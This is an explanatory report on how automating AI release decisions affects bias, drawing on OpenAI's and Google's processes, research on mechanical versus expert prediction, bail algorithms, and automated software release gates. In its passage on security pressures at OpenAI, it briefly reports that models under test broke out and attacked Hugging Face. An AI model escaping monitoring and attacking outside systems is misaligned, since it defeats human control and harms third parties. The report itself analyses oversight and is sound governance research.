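# Automating the decision to release an AI system: effects on bias in safety judgements

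## How AI release decisions are made and where bias enters

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an AI system, or an update to one, available to the developer's own staff or to the public. For the most capable systems, the choice depends on evidence about safety, such as whether the system could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, whether it acts against its instructions, and whether its safeguards work. Someone has to judge from that evidence whether the system is safe enough, often with a launch date in mind. Software now does part of this work by running tests, scoring the answers and comparing the scores with limits that people set in advance. The question is whether this automation makes the judgement less biased. "Bias" here means a statistical error that consistently leans one way, for instance towards release, rather than discrimination by an AI system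 against a group of people.

Developers have largely written their own procedures for deciding whether to release an AI system. After the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which describe how each intends to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses the twelve against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly relies on these frameworks to hold the companies to account.

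### From candidate model to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. It is concerned with harm on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each danger, it defines two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

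A candidate model first goes through automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that, if reached, suggests the model may have reached one of the levels. Testers try to find the most the model can do by using its highest settings and a variant that almost never refuses requests. Staff then compile the scores, with notes on anything that affects their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders.

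The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed a level, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which means red-teaming (specialists attack the model to find its weaknesses), laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. If the model has crossed a level, a second report describes how the harm could occur, which safeguards are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. For major releases, OpenAI also publishes its test results and its reasons, usually in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings.

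That version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. Each is a release gate, a check that a system must pass before it moves to the next stage. One model therefore goes through several release decisions, ending with the public launch.

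### Where judgement enters

People exercise discretion well before the chief executive's decision, starting with the choice of tests, which a short schedule can limit. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

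The kind of test matters as much as the number. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. In November 2026, the newspaper Business Standard cited research by the developer Anthropic and pointed out that a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on such a test and still fail a person in distress, who may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Single-question tests would also miss a model that refuses a request at first but complies after several follow-up questions.

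People then have to interpret the test results. OpenAI defines the "High" level for biology as meaningful help to a novice in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Automated tests measure only proxies for this, so somebody has to decide what score on a proxy amounts to meaningful help. OpenAI's framework also leaves the finding to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about whether a test was sound. This is reasonable because tests are sometimes faulty, but it also lets a panel discount a score it dislikes.

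OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The Safety Advisory Group only advises. Company leadership appoints its members and can waive its review and decide without it. A launch can also bypass review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in the court case between Elon Musk and the company that certain test versions of ChatGPT were released in India, through OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, without initial safety or board approval. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, she said the lapse mattered even if the versions were entirely safe, because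 people need to know that a company follows its safety processes reliably.

### Four degrees of automation

"Automating the release decision" can mean quite different things, depending on how much of this discretion remains.

| Degree | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated running | Puts the test questions to the model and records the answers | Score the answers, interpret the scores, decide |
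| Automated scoring | Also marks the answers | Interpret the scores, decide |
| Automated recommendation | Also applies a fixed rule that turns scores into "release" or "hold back" | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Automated decision | Also releases or blocks the system | Design the tests and the rule beforehand |

OpenAI's published process includes automated running and scoring of evaluations, but not an automated release decision. It partly automates the recommendation, because the panel can stop its assessment when a score falls below the indicative threshold.

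Each step removes a different kind of discretion. Automated scoring stops two graders from marking the same answer differently, although an AI judge, a language model that makes its own errors, may do the marking instead. A fixed rule for recommendations leaves less room to explain away a bad score. Requiring a person to approve the recommendation restores some of that room and introduces automation bias, people's tendency to accept an automated verdict without enough checking. Only automating the decision itself prevents people from waiving the rule, though they can still rewrite it.

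In all four, people still choose the tests and the threshold, the score at which a gate's verdict changes. They do so earlier, ideally before they know how the model performed. Fixing tests, thresholds or predictions before the results are known is called pre-commitment, and much of the case for automation rests on it. A committee could in principle get the same benefit by writing down its criteria in advance and sticking to them. A threshold can also become outdated, for example when models score so high on a test that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability (saturation).

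### Bias and noise

To see what a fixed rule can and cannot repair, it helps to split error into two parts. Bias is the average error, the distance by which judgements as a group miss the truth in one direction. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgements that should be the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave the relation between them in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

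mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, so large errors count for much more than small ones. Noise in this formula is the standard deviation of the judgements.

Suppose a system's true risk is 10 on some agreed scale, and three reviewers estimate it at 4, 7 and 10. Their errors are −6, −3 and 0, and the squares of those errors average 15. The mean estimate is 7, which is 3 too low, so bias accounts for 3² = 9 of the 15. The estimates differ from their mean by −3, 0 and +3, and the squares of those differences average 6, which is the part due to noise.

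Replacing the reviewers with a rule that always returns 7 reduces the error from 15 to 9, because it removes the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging the three reviewers' scores would achieve the same reduction without software. A rule modelled on the most lenient reviewer would always return 4 and have an error of 36, more than twice that of the reviewers.

The advantage of a rule is that its error is constant. If experience shows that its estimates are 3 too low, adding 3 corrects them completely, but adding 3 to each reviewer's estimate still leaves an error of 6.

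A release gate has to produce a yes or a no, though, and a method with a smaller squared error can still make more wrong decisions. A false pass releases a system that fails the gate's standard, and a false block holds back a system that meets it. If the gate blocks anything with a risk of 8 or more, it should block the system with a true risk of 10. Two of the three reviewers would let that system through, so with one reviewer picked at random the chance of a false pass is two in three. Under the rule that always returns 7, a false pass is certain, even though the rule has the smaller squared error. If the reviewers' scores had been scattered around the right answer, removing the scatter would have helped. Whether less noise means fewer bad releases depends on where bias puts the scores relative to the threshold.

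Noise is also easier to detect than bias. Kahneman recommended a "noise audit", in which people who do the same job judge the same realistic case separately. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent. A developer could run such an audit by asking a handful of reviewers to judge the same Capabilities Report, and nobody would need to know the model's true risk. The audit cannot detect a shared bias, because reviewers who all underestimate the risk by the same amount will agree perfectly. Detecting shared bias requires comparing judgements with what happened after release, and for rare catastrophes there are very few outcomes to compare.

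Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. He cautions that they can also perpetuate discrimination when their inputs reflect it. He is writing about government agencies, but the caution also applies to release gates, because a threshold chosen by people who badly want to launch reflects that desire.

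### Sources of bias

Commercial pressure is the most obvious source of bias in these judgements, and Google's launch of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is an example. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that Google's leadership declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google scored its products' readiness for release in several categories. That December, its AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told the responsible innovation group that products still had to score 100 percent on child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent, rather than 99, might be enough on "fairness". The following March, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled a risk evaluation by members of her team that had found Bard was not ready.

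Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. Some employees also thought Google had tested enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The episode therefore does not show that the release was a mistake, but it does show that managers could lower the acceptable score after a rival's launch, even at a company with numerical scores and a formal review.

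Other pressures exist even without competitors. One is sunk cost, the money and time already spent on a model. Both are gone whether or not the model is released, so they should not affect the safety judgement, but a team that has spent a year on a system will find it hard to shelve. Another is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and more readily believe evidence that fits existing beliefs. A panel that expects a model to be safe may check the test for flaws after a bad result but accept a good result without checking. Even if its checks are competent, making them only after bad results biases the panel's judgement.

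Groupthink, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, is a plausible risk wherever the people who want a launch also choose the reviewers. It fits the Bard case poorly, because many people expressed doubts but had little effect on the decision. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message against launching Bard, and many agreed with its criticism of Bard's answers.

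Alarm after an incident usually pushes reviewers towards blocking a release. Reviewers who have just watched one kind of failure may see it everywhere, and nobody wants to approve the next one. OpenAI has felt pressure both to release quickly and to be more cautious. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, in The New York Times, reported that in 2026 two employees worried about poor monitoring of models during tests, and executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to keep the release on time. Models under test later broke out and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously. Since the attack, it has added requirements that, by its own account, slow its releases. This need not be an overreaction, because a developer that learns from an incident that its containment is weak ought to raise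 its estimate of the risk. The response becomes biased when the estimate rises by more than the evidence warrants, or when reviewers tighten every release check because one of them failed.

A false pass can lead to public harm. The company can easily see the revenue lost to a false block, but the mistake seldom comes to light because nobody sees how the withheld system would have behaved. A developer that adjusts its release gates only after visible accidents will therefore learn a lot about false passes and almost nothing about false blocks.

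### The threshold as a value judgement

Even a panel free of bias and noise would still have to decide how much risk is too much. In the simplest version, release makes sense if

probability of harm × loss < benefit

where the loss is the damage if the harm occurs and the benefit is what people gain from having the system. If the loss would be 200 times the benefit, the probability has to be below 1/200, or 0.5%.

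Two reviewers can agree that the probability is 0.3% and still vote differently. One thinks the loss would be 200 times the benefit and votes to release. The other puts it at 1,000 times, which lowers the limit to 0.1%, and votes to hold back. They may agree on all the facts and disagree only about how much a life or a delayed medicine counts, in which case further testing will not settle the matter. This difference is not noise in the error formula's sense, because there is no single true value that both are trying to estimate. Setting a fixed threshold ends the argument by choosing one weighting of loss against benefit.

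It therefore matters who picks the answer. If a company collects the whole benefit of a release but would bear only a tenth of the loss, its own loss is 20 times its benefit, and its limit rises from 0.5% to 5%. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object on similar grounds that companies have largely defined the thresholds themselves, though the risks fall on everyone. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. They also recommend margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. For example, a developer that suspects its estimates could be half the true figure can halve the limit to 0.25%.

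Published frameworks seldom make the trade-off this explicit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without giving a probability. An executive who believes the chance of harm is 1% and approves the release has still, on this formula, implicitly valued the loss at less than 100 times the benefit.

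## Fixed rules compared with expert judgement in medicine and the courts

Psychologists were comparing formulas with experts decades before there were AI systems to release, and their results are the strongest evidence for automating judgement. The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which distinguished two ways of forecasting from the facts of a case. In the clinical method, a professional considers the facts and forms an opinion, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical, or mechanical, method, a formula or table combines the facts. People may still gather and rate the facts, for instance after an interview. Only the last step follows a fixed rule, which makes the method "potentially 100% reproducible" (Aegisdottir, 2006).

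Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that about 20 studies had compared expert judgement with a statistical method by 1954, and that the statistical method did as well or better in every one. In a 1989 article in the journal Science, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl counted nearly 100 studies and reached much the same conclusion. They also wrote that a fair comparison must give the expert and the formula the same information and test the formula on new cases, because it will look better than it is on the cases used to build it.

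A later meta-analysis of 136 studies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' judgement. Mechanical prediction did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Neither method had a clear lead in the rest. The difference remained when clinicians were more experienced, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had interview material. Meehl estimated that clinicians did better in no more than 5% of studies, in a 1996 preface to his book that Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

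The typical result is therefore a modest advantage for the formula, or a tie.

### Why simple formulas do well

Some of the formulas that beat experts were very crude. A linear formula multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best predict the outcomes of past cases. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, instead examined formulas with equal weights, weights that imitated a judge's, and random weights with only the direction right, so that, for example, a better exam result always raised the forecast. The table gives the correlation between forecast and outcome in five studies, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

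| What was predicted | Average judge | Imitation of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
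| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five studies. In the first study, only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. The admissions committee's 0.19 in the fourth row deserves some caution because it is based on only 23 of the 111 students.

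One reason for the advantage is that a formula applies the same weights every time, whereas a person may care most about exam results in the morning and be swayed by a reference letter in the afternoon. This would explain why an imitation of a judge, which applies the judge's general policy consistently, tends to outperform the judge. But random weights did about as well as the imitations, so the judges' particular weights evidently added little beyond whether each fact counts for or against.

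The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. According to Dawes, fitted weights need roughly 15 to 20 past cases per predictor to be worth using. Fitted weights clearly did better in the first study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score. In the student-grade studies, which had 90 students and 10 predictors, or 9 students per predictor, equal weights did better.

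Combining facts also helps in its own right. Suppose there are M predictors on a common scale, each with a correlation of r with the outcome and c with each other. The equal-weight total then has a correlation with the outcome of

M × r / √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

If four predictors each have a correlation of r = 0.3 with the outcome and c = 0.2 with one another, their total has a correlation of 0.47 with the outcome. If the four are copies of one another (c = 1), the total's correlation stays at 0.3, so four safety tests that all measure the same thing predict the outcome no better than one.

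A panel might rate a candidate AI model from 0 to 10 on three dangers, with 10 the worst, and block any model that averages more than 5.5. With equal weights, a model that scores 8 for dangerous capability, 3 for disobedience and 4 for weak safeguards averages (8 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 5, so it passes. A reviewer who combines the same scores by feel might decide differently from one month to the next. Just after a hacking incident, she might count capability double and get (16 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 5.75, which blocks the model. A month later, after reading about a disobedient model, she might count disobedience double and get (8 + 6 + 4) / 4 = 4.5, which passes it. Fixed weights prevent this inconsistency, but they can produce the same error every time. If capability should count double, a panel that uses equal weights will always pass this model when it should block it.

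Experts are still needed. Dawes explains the whole pattern by saying that people are good at choosing and rating the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom later died. The doctors rated features of each biopsy and then its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the ratings of the separate features predicted it once a formula combined them.

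These correlations reveal little about bias, however, because a correlation only measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the outcomes. Subtracting 3 from every risk estimate would not change the correlation, but more systems would fall below the threshold. Dawes's evidence is that formulas rank cases better than experts do. Whether formulas are also less biased towards one verdict depends on where people set the threshold.

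### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American bail judges face a choice more like a release panel's. They predict harm from incomplete evidence, then either let a defendant go home until trial or keep the person in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared New York City judges with a machine-learning algorithm, using 758,027 cases. The algorithm used the current charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record to estimate the chance that a released defendant would fail to return to court. In the study's headline figures, "crime" mostly means this failure to return, because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

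Comparing fixed rules with judges' decisions is difficult because court records show what happens after a defendant is released, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes it to testing a new system on data from the decision system it is meant to improve. Estimating the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants is risky, because judges may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file omits.

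Kleinberg's team avoided part of the problem because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each see 100 defendants, with the lenient one releasing 90 and the strict one 80. The researchers have the algorithm pick the 10 it rates riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be jailed, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. Random assignment means the two judges' defendants were alike to begin with, and the outcomes are known for everyone in the comparison.

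On this comparison, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing 48.2% as many additional defendants, or a 75.8% larger reduction at the same detention rate.

The method can only test rules that jail more people than the lenient judges did. To test a rule that ranked every defendant, including those who had been jailed, the team had to estimate whether the jailed defendants would have offended if released. They then repeated the calculation assuming the worst case, in which every jailed defendant would have offended. With the same share of defendants in jail, the algorithm would have reduced crime by 24.7% on the favourable estimate and 14.4% in the worst case. With crime held constant, it could have jailed 41.9% fewer people, or 18.5% fewer in the worst case. The 2018 article adds that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that these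 gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

These gains are simulated, and a court that adopted the algorithm would still have to get judges to follow it. In a later study of New York's judges, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions that did not fit "expected utility maximization", meaning a consistent weighing of the risks on each side. He also concluded that handing the decisions to an algorithm would not necessarily improve the outcomes.

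Not every algorithm predicts better than people. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and courts have consulted it for over a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it is no more accurate than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The case for a fixed rule therefore has to rest on tests of that particular rule, which are harder to carry out when a developer or court keeps the formula secret.

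### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to following a formula without exception. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would still rely on the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are so rare. The equivalent for a release gate might be the discovery that the test questions had leaked into a model's training data. The scores would look fine, but anyone who knew about the leak would know to ignore them.

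An expert who can override the rule can catch exceptions that it misses, but experts see exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula made more wrong changes than right ones. They thought clinicians might do better by overriding it less often, but had little evidence either way.

Much better evidence comes from bail courts in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. This separates skill from leniency. A judge who overrides only to release more people will match the algorithm, while one who overrides because she thinks it has misjudged the defendant will do better or worse depending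 on whether she is right.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random ones. These figures come from a working paper and rely on differences between judges to extrapolate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, though several methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

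The two groups differed in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall. A review panel that tightens every check after one alarming incident could be making the same mistake.

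A minority of experts can recognise real "broken legs", the unusual facts that justify overriding a formula. These experts would be hard to identify in advance, because the stronger and weaker judges had similar years of experience and differed little in background, except that former law enforcement officers were more common among the weaker judges. People are also tempted to abandon a good formula because its mistakes look foolish. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although, as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

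### Formulas trained on biased records

A formula can also predict the wrong thing consistently. Courts want to predict offending, but their records show arrests. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate, 20%, and police catch half of the offenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The records will show rearrest rates of 10% and 5%. A formula based on these records will consistently rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it will look accurate when checked against later arrests.

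*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. The researchers trained simple and complex models on rearrests, then tested them on simulated offending, because actual offending is not observed directly. Giving a model more information can make it worse. For example, the location of an arrest may help predict the next arrest, since police patrol some areas more heavily, but add error to a prediction of crime. Leaving location out can therefore improve a model's predictions of crime even if it predicts arrests less accurately.

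A more reliable record helps, but it can be less complete. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes models trained on convictions instead of arrests, because a conviction requires much stronger evidence. The models then miss every crime that did not end in a conviction, including those the police never detected.

An algorithm trained on biased human decisions can be less biased than the people who made them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a model in which noise in human decisions helps an algorithm to correct the bias. A prejudiced but inconsistent hiring manager will sometimes hire a person whom the prejudice would normally exclude. If that person does well, the algorithm can learn from the result. An equally prejudiced but consistent manager produces no such evidence. The model predicts that, even in favourable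 conditions, an algorithm will probably reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

### What carries over to AI releases

The measured gains in accuracy do not carry over to frontier releases. The bail algorithm learned from a huge number of defendants who faced bail decisions under the same law and whose later behaviour the courts recorded. By Dawes's rule of thumb, a formula that fits weights to ten test scores would need 150 to 200 past releases with known outcomes. If each of the twelve companies that published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit released four major models a year, reaching that number would take three to four years. By then, models might have saturated several of the tests. Catastrophes would also, hopefully, be too rare among those releases for the formula to learn to predict them. A developer could fit the formula to reported incidents instead, but would then find the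 most danger wherever it had monitored most closely.

It is even harder to tell whether a model was rightly blocked. A developer usually makes one decision about each model, so there are no lenient and strict panels to compare across randomly assigned cases. The worst-case assumption from the bail study does not help, because if every blocked model is assumed to be one that would have done harm, no block can count as a mistake and nobody can tell whether the gate is too strict. Letting employees use a blocked model gives some evidence of how it behaves, but little about what outside attackers would do with it. Automation could reduce the evidence further, because the bail study relied on disagreement between judges, and a gate that treats similar models identically removes that disagreement.

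The way these formulas combine scores is also doubtful for safety decisions. When critics objected that correlations ignore how much harm different errors do, Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, which requires a good ranking. A release panel more often has to decide whether a single model is safe enough. Averaging also lets good scores cancel a terrible one. In the earlier example, a model that scored 10 for dangerous capability and 1 on each of the other dangers would average 4 and pass. A rule that blocks a model when any score crosses its own limit is just as consistent and avoids that mistake.

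Linear formulas also need a higher value on each score to be consistently better or consistently worse across cases. Refusal rates may not meet this condition, as the earlier example of questions about suicide illustrates.

A fixed rule for releasing AI systems is still consistent, because it applies the same arithmetic each time and needs no data on past outcomes. Settling the weights beforehand is also still valuable. The nearest precedent is a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to replace their standard ammunition with hollow-point bullets and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated the question of what a bullet should achieve from the question of how well each bullet achieved it. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding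 serious injury, and sparing bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on those criteria without deciding how much each criterion mattered. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, the researchers made them equal.

The formula selected a bullet that the experts had rated as better at stopping attackers than the standard one and less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties accepted it. The case shows that a fixed rule can settle an argument without outcome data by separating the experts' estimates from the policymakers' values. It is not evidence that the rule predicted injuries better than a committee would have. A bad choice was also fairly unlikely, because only eight bullets were not plainly inferior to some other, and any sensible weighting would have led to one of those eight.

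How much to restrict overrides is less clear. Bail cases resemble one another, so a judge who sees an exception in many of them is probably mistaken. Justified exceptions should be more common with frontier models, because a new model may differ from its predecessors in ways that no test anticipated. A panel that records its reasons for each override before a release can at least check them later against how the model behaved, though this is seldom possible if the override blocks the model.

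Routine software updates are much more like the bail cases. A large company ships thousands of them, many are alike, and engineers can often see within hours whether one has gone wrong.

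## Automated release gates in software and in language-model applications

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google program that checks hundreds of thousands of changes to the company's running services every day. The release decision is close to fully automated. The program returns PASS or FAIL for each change, and other software then continues the release, reverses it or alerts an engineer.

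### Canary releases

The program relies on canary releases, in which a small share of users' requests goes to the new version for a limited time while the old version handles the rest. Tests before release never reproduce real use completely, so some faults appear only when real requests arrive.

In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a tool that Google and Netflix developed together. The release software sends perhaps 1% of requests to the new version. It also starts a fresh copy of the old version, because a server that has just started can behave differently from one that has run for weeks. Kayenta then compares the new version with this fresh copy on measures that the service's owner has chosen, such as the error rate. It runs a statistical test on each measure and uses preset weights to combine the results into a score from 0 to 100. A high score sends the new version to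 more users, a middling score can trigger a request for human approval, and a low score triggers a rollback to the old version.

In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty new version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of requests, 1% of all requests fail until the rollback (20% × 5%), compared with 20% if it went to everyone at once. A total error rate of 1% may look normal and hide the fault, so the software has to measure the old and new versions separately.

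Without such tools, an engineer looks at graphs and logs and decides whether the new version seems healthy. Kaul and Phillips call this method "prone to human bias and error". They were promoting Kayenta and did not measure the bias, but an engineer who has spent months on a feature has a motive to explain away a small rise in errors.

Google advises using no more than about a dozen measures, chosen because they reflect problems for users. A measure such as processor use can rise without harming users, and engineers may ignore or switch off a gate that keeps blocking good releases because of it. Limits that are too loose let bad releases through.

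Google's engineers have sometimes ignored a FAIL verdict and released a broken version. Davidovič and Beyer attribute many of these incidents to mistrust of complex automation, and the program's developers responded by adding plain-language explanations to its verdicts. The program learns what is normal from earlier releases, so it eventually stops flagging a dangerous change if an engineer keeps resubmitting it. When it has no earlier releases to learn from, it uses its most lenient settings. That may be reasonable for a web service, but it would be a bad default for a frontier model, whose novelty is a reason for more care.

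The evidence that canary releases prevent harm comes mostly from the companies that use them. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that Google's program has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report noticeably more such outages in groups that do not use it. Those groups may differ in other ways, though, such as how carefully they test. Google's team considered an experiment in which the program would let through some changes that failed, but expected no clear result because many other factors affect how bad an outage becomes. Waze, a navigation app company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud.

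Companies that release software often can monitor how well their release process works. Google points to four measures from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme on software delivery: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly the team restores service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. A company that replaces a manager's approval with an automatic gate can use the last measure to see within weeks whether more bad changes get through.

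### Error budgets

While a canary release tests one change, an error budget limits how much failure a service may accumulate before its team has to stop releasing changes. In the procedure described in Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set a reliability target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the budget is the remaining 0.1%. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

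The budget is meant to settle a recurring argument about how much risk to take. Google judges its developers largely on how fast they deliver new features, and its reliability engineers on how stable the service is, so the two groups tend to disagree. Google wants them to decide using a number they have both agreed on, rather than "politics, fear, or hope". The budget also gives developers a reason to be careful, because a bad release can use up the allowance they need for the next one. The budget only works if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

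Some discretion remains. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen its target, which enlarges the budget, and under Thurgood's policy the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. A company under competitive pressure could use either of these to get the release it wants. Before Bard's launch, a Google manager similarly suggested that lower fairness scores might be enough.

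An error budget can also delay a sound release because of an outage the team did not cause, since Google counts network failures against its budgets. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep writing features during a release freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

### Gates for language-model applications

Conventional software usually gives the same output for the same input, so each test can have a single right answer. A chatbot may word its reply differently each time, so a gate needs a way to judge whether the reply is good enough. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a gate for a marketing assistant that a company was still testing internally. Whenever developers merged new code, software put a set of test questions to the assistant and scored the results on five criteria.

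| Criterion | What the gate measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of tests completed without a detected fault | At least 80% |
| Context | Share of multi-step research tests in which the assistant kept track of the conversation | At least 90% |
| Latency | Time within which 95% of replies arrive | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety | Share of safety tests passed, including attempts to trick the assistant | At least 95% |
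| Evidence | Share of replies needing a source that cite one | At least 80% |

The gate promotes a version that meets all five criteria and rejects one that scores below 70% of the pass mark on any criterion (below 56% for evidence). Engineers investigate versions that fall in between.

Over four weeks, the gate ran 38 times. It rejected the versions in the first two runs, because only half of the replies that needed a source cited one, and promoted the versions in the other 36. Safety scores stayed between 96% and 100%, so the safety criterion never changed a decision. Maiorano reports that no promoted version led to a later rollback. Because the same gate would have triggered any rollback, this is evidence that scores were stable but does not prove that the promoted versions were good enough.

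The pass marks were based partly on the assistant's earlier performance. Its task success rate had been about 92% to 95%, and Maiorano chose a pass mark of 80% to allow for ordinary variation. A pass mark chosen this way can detect a large drop in quality, but it does not establish that failing one task in five is acceptable.

The paper's pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, also contains an error that shows how a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. The pseudocode rejects a version when any measure is below 70% of its target, even when that measure is latency, where lower is better. As written, it would reject an assistant with a latency of 8 seconds and could promote one with a latency of 20 seconds. The working gate did not behave this way in the logged decisions.

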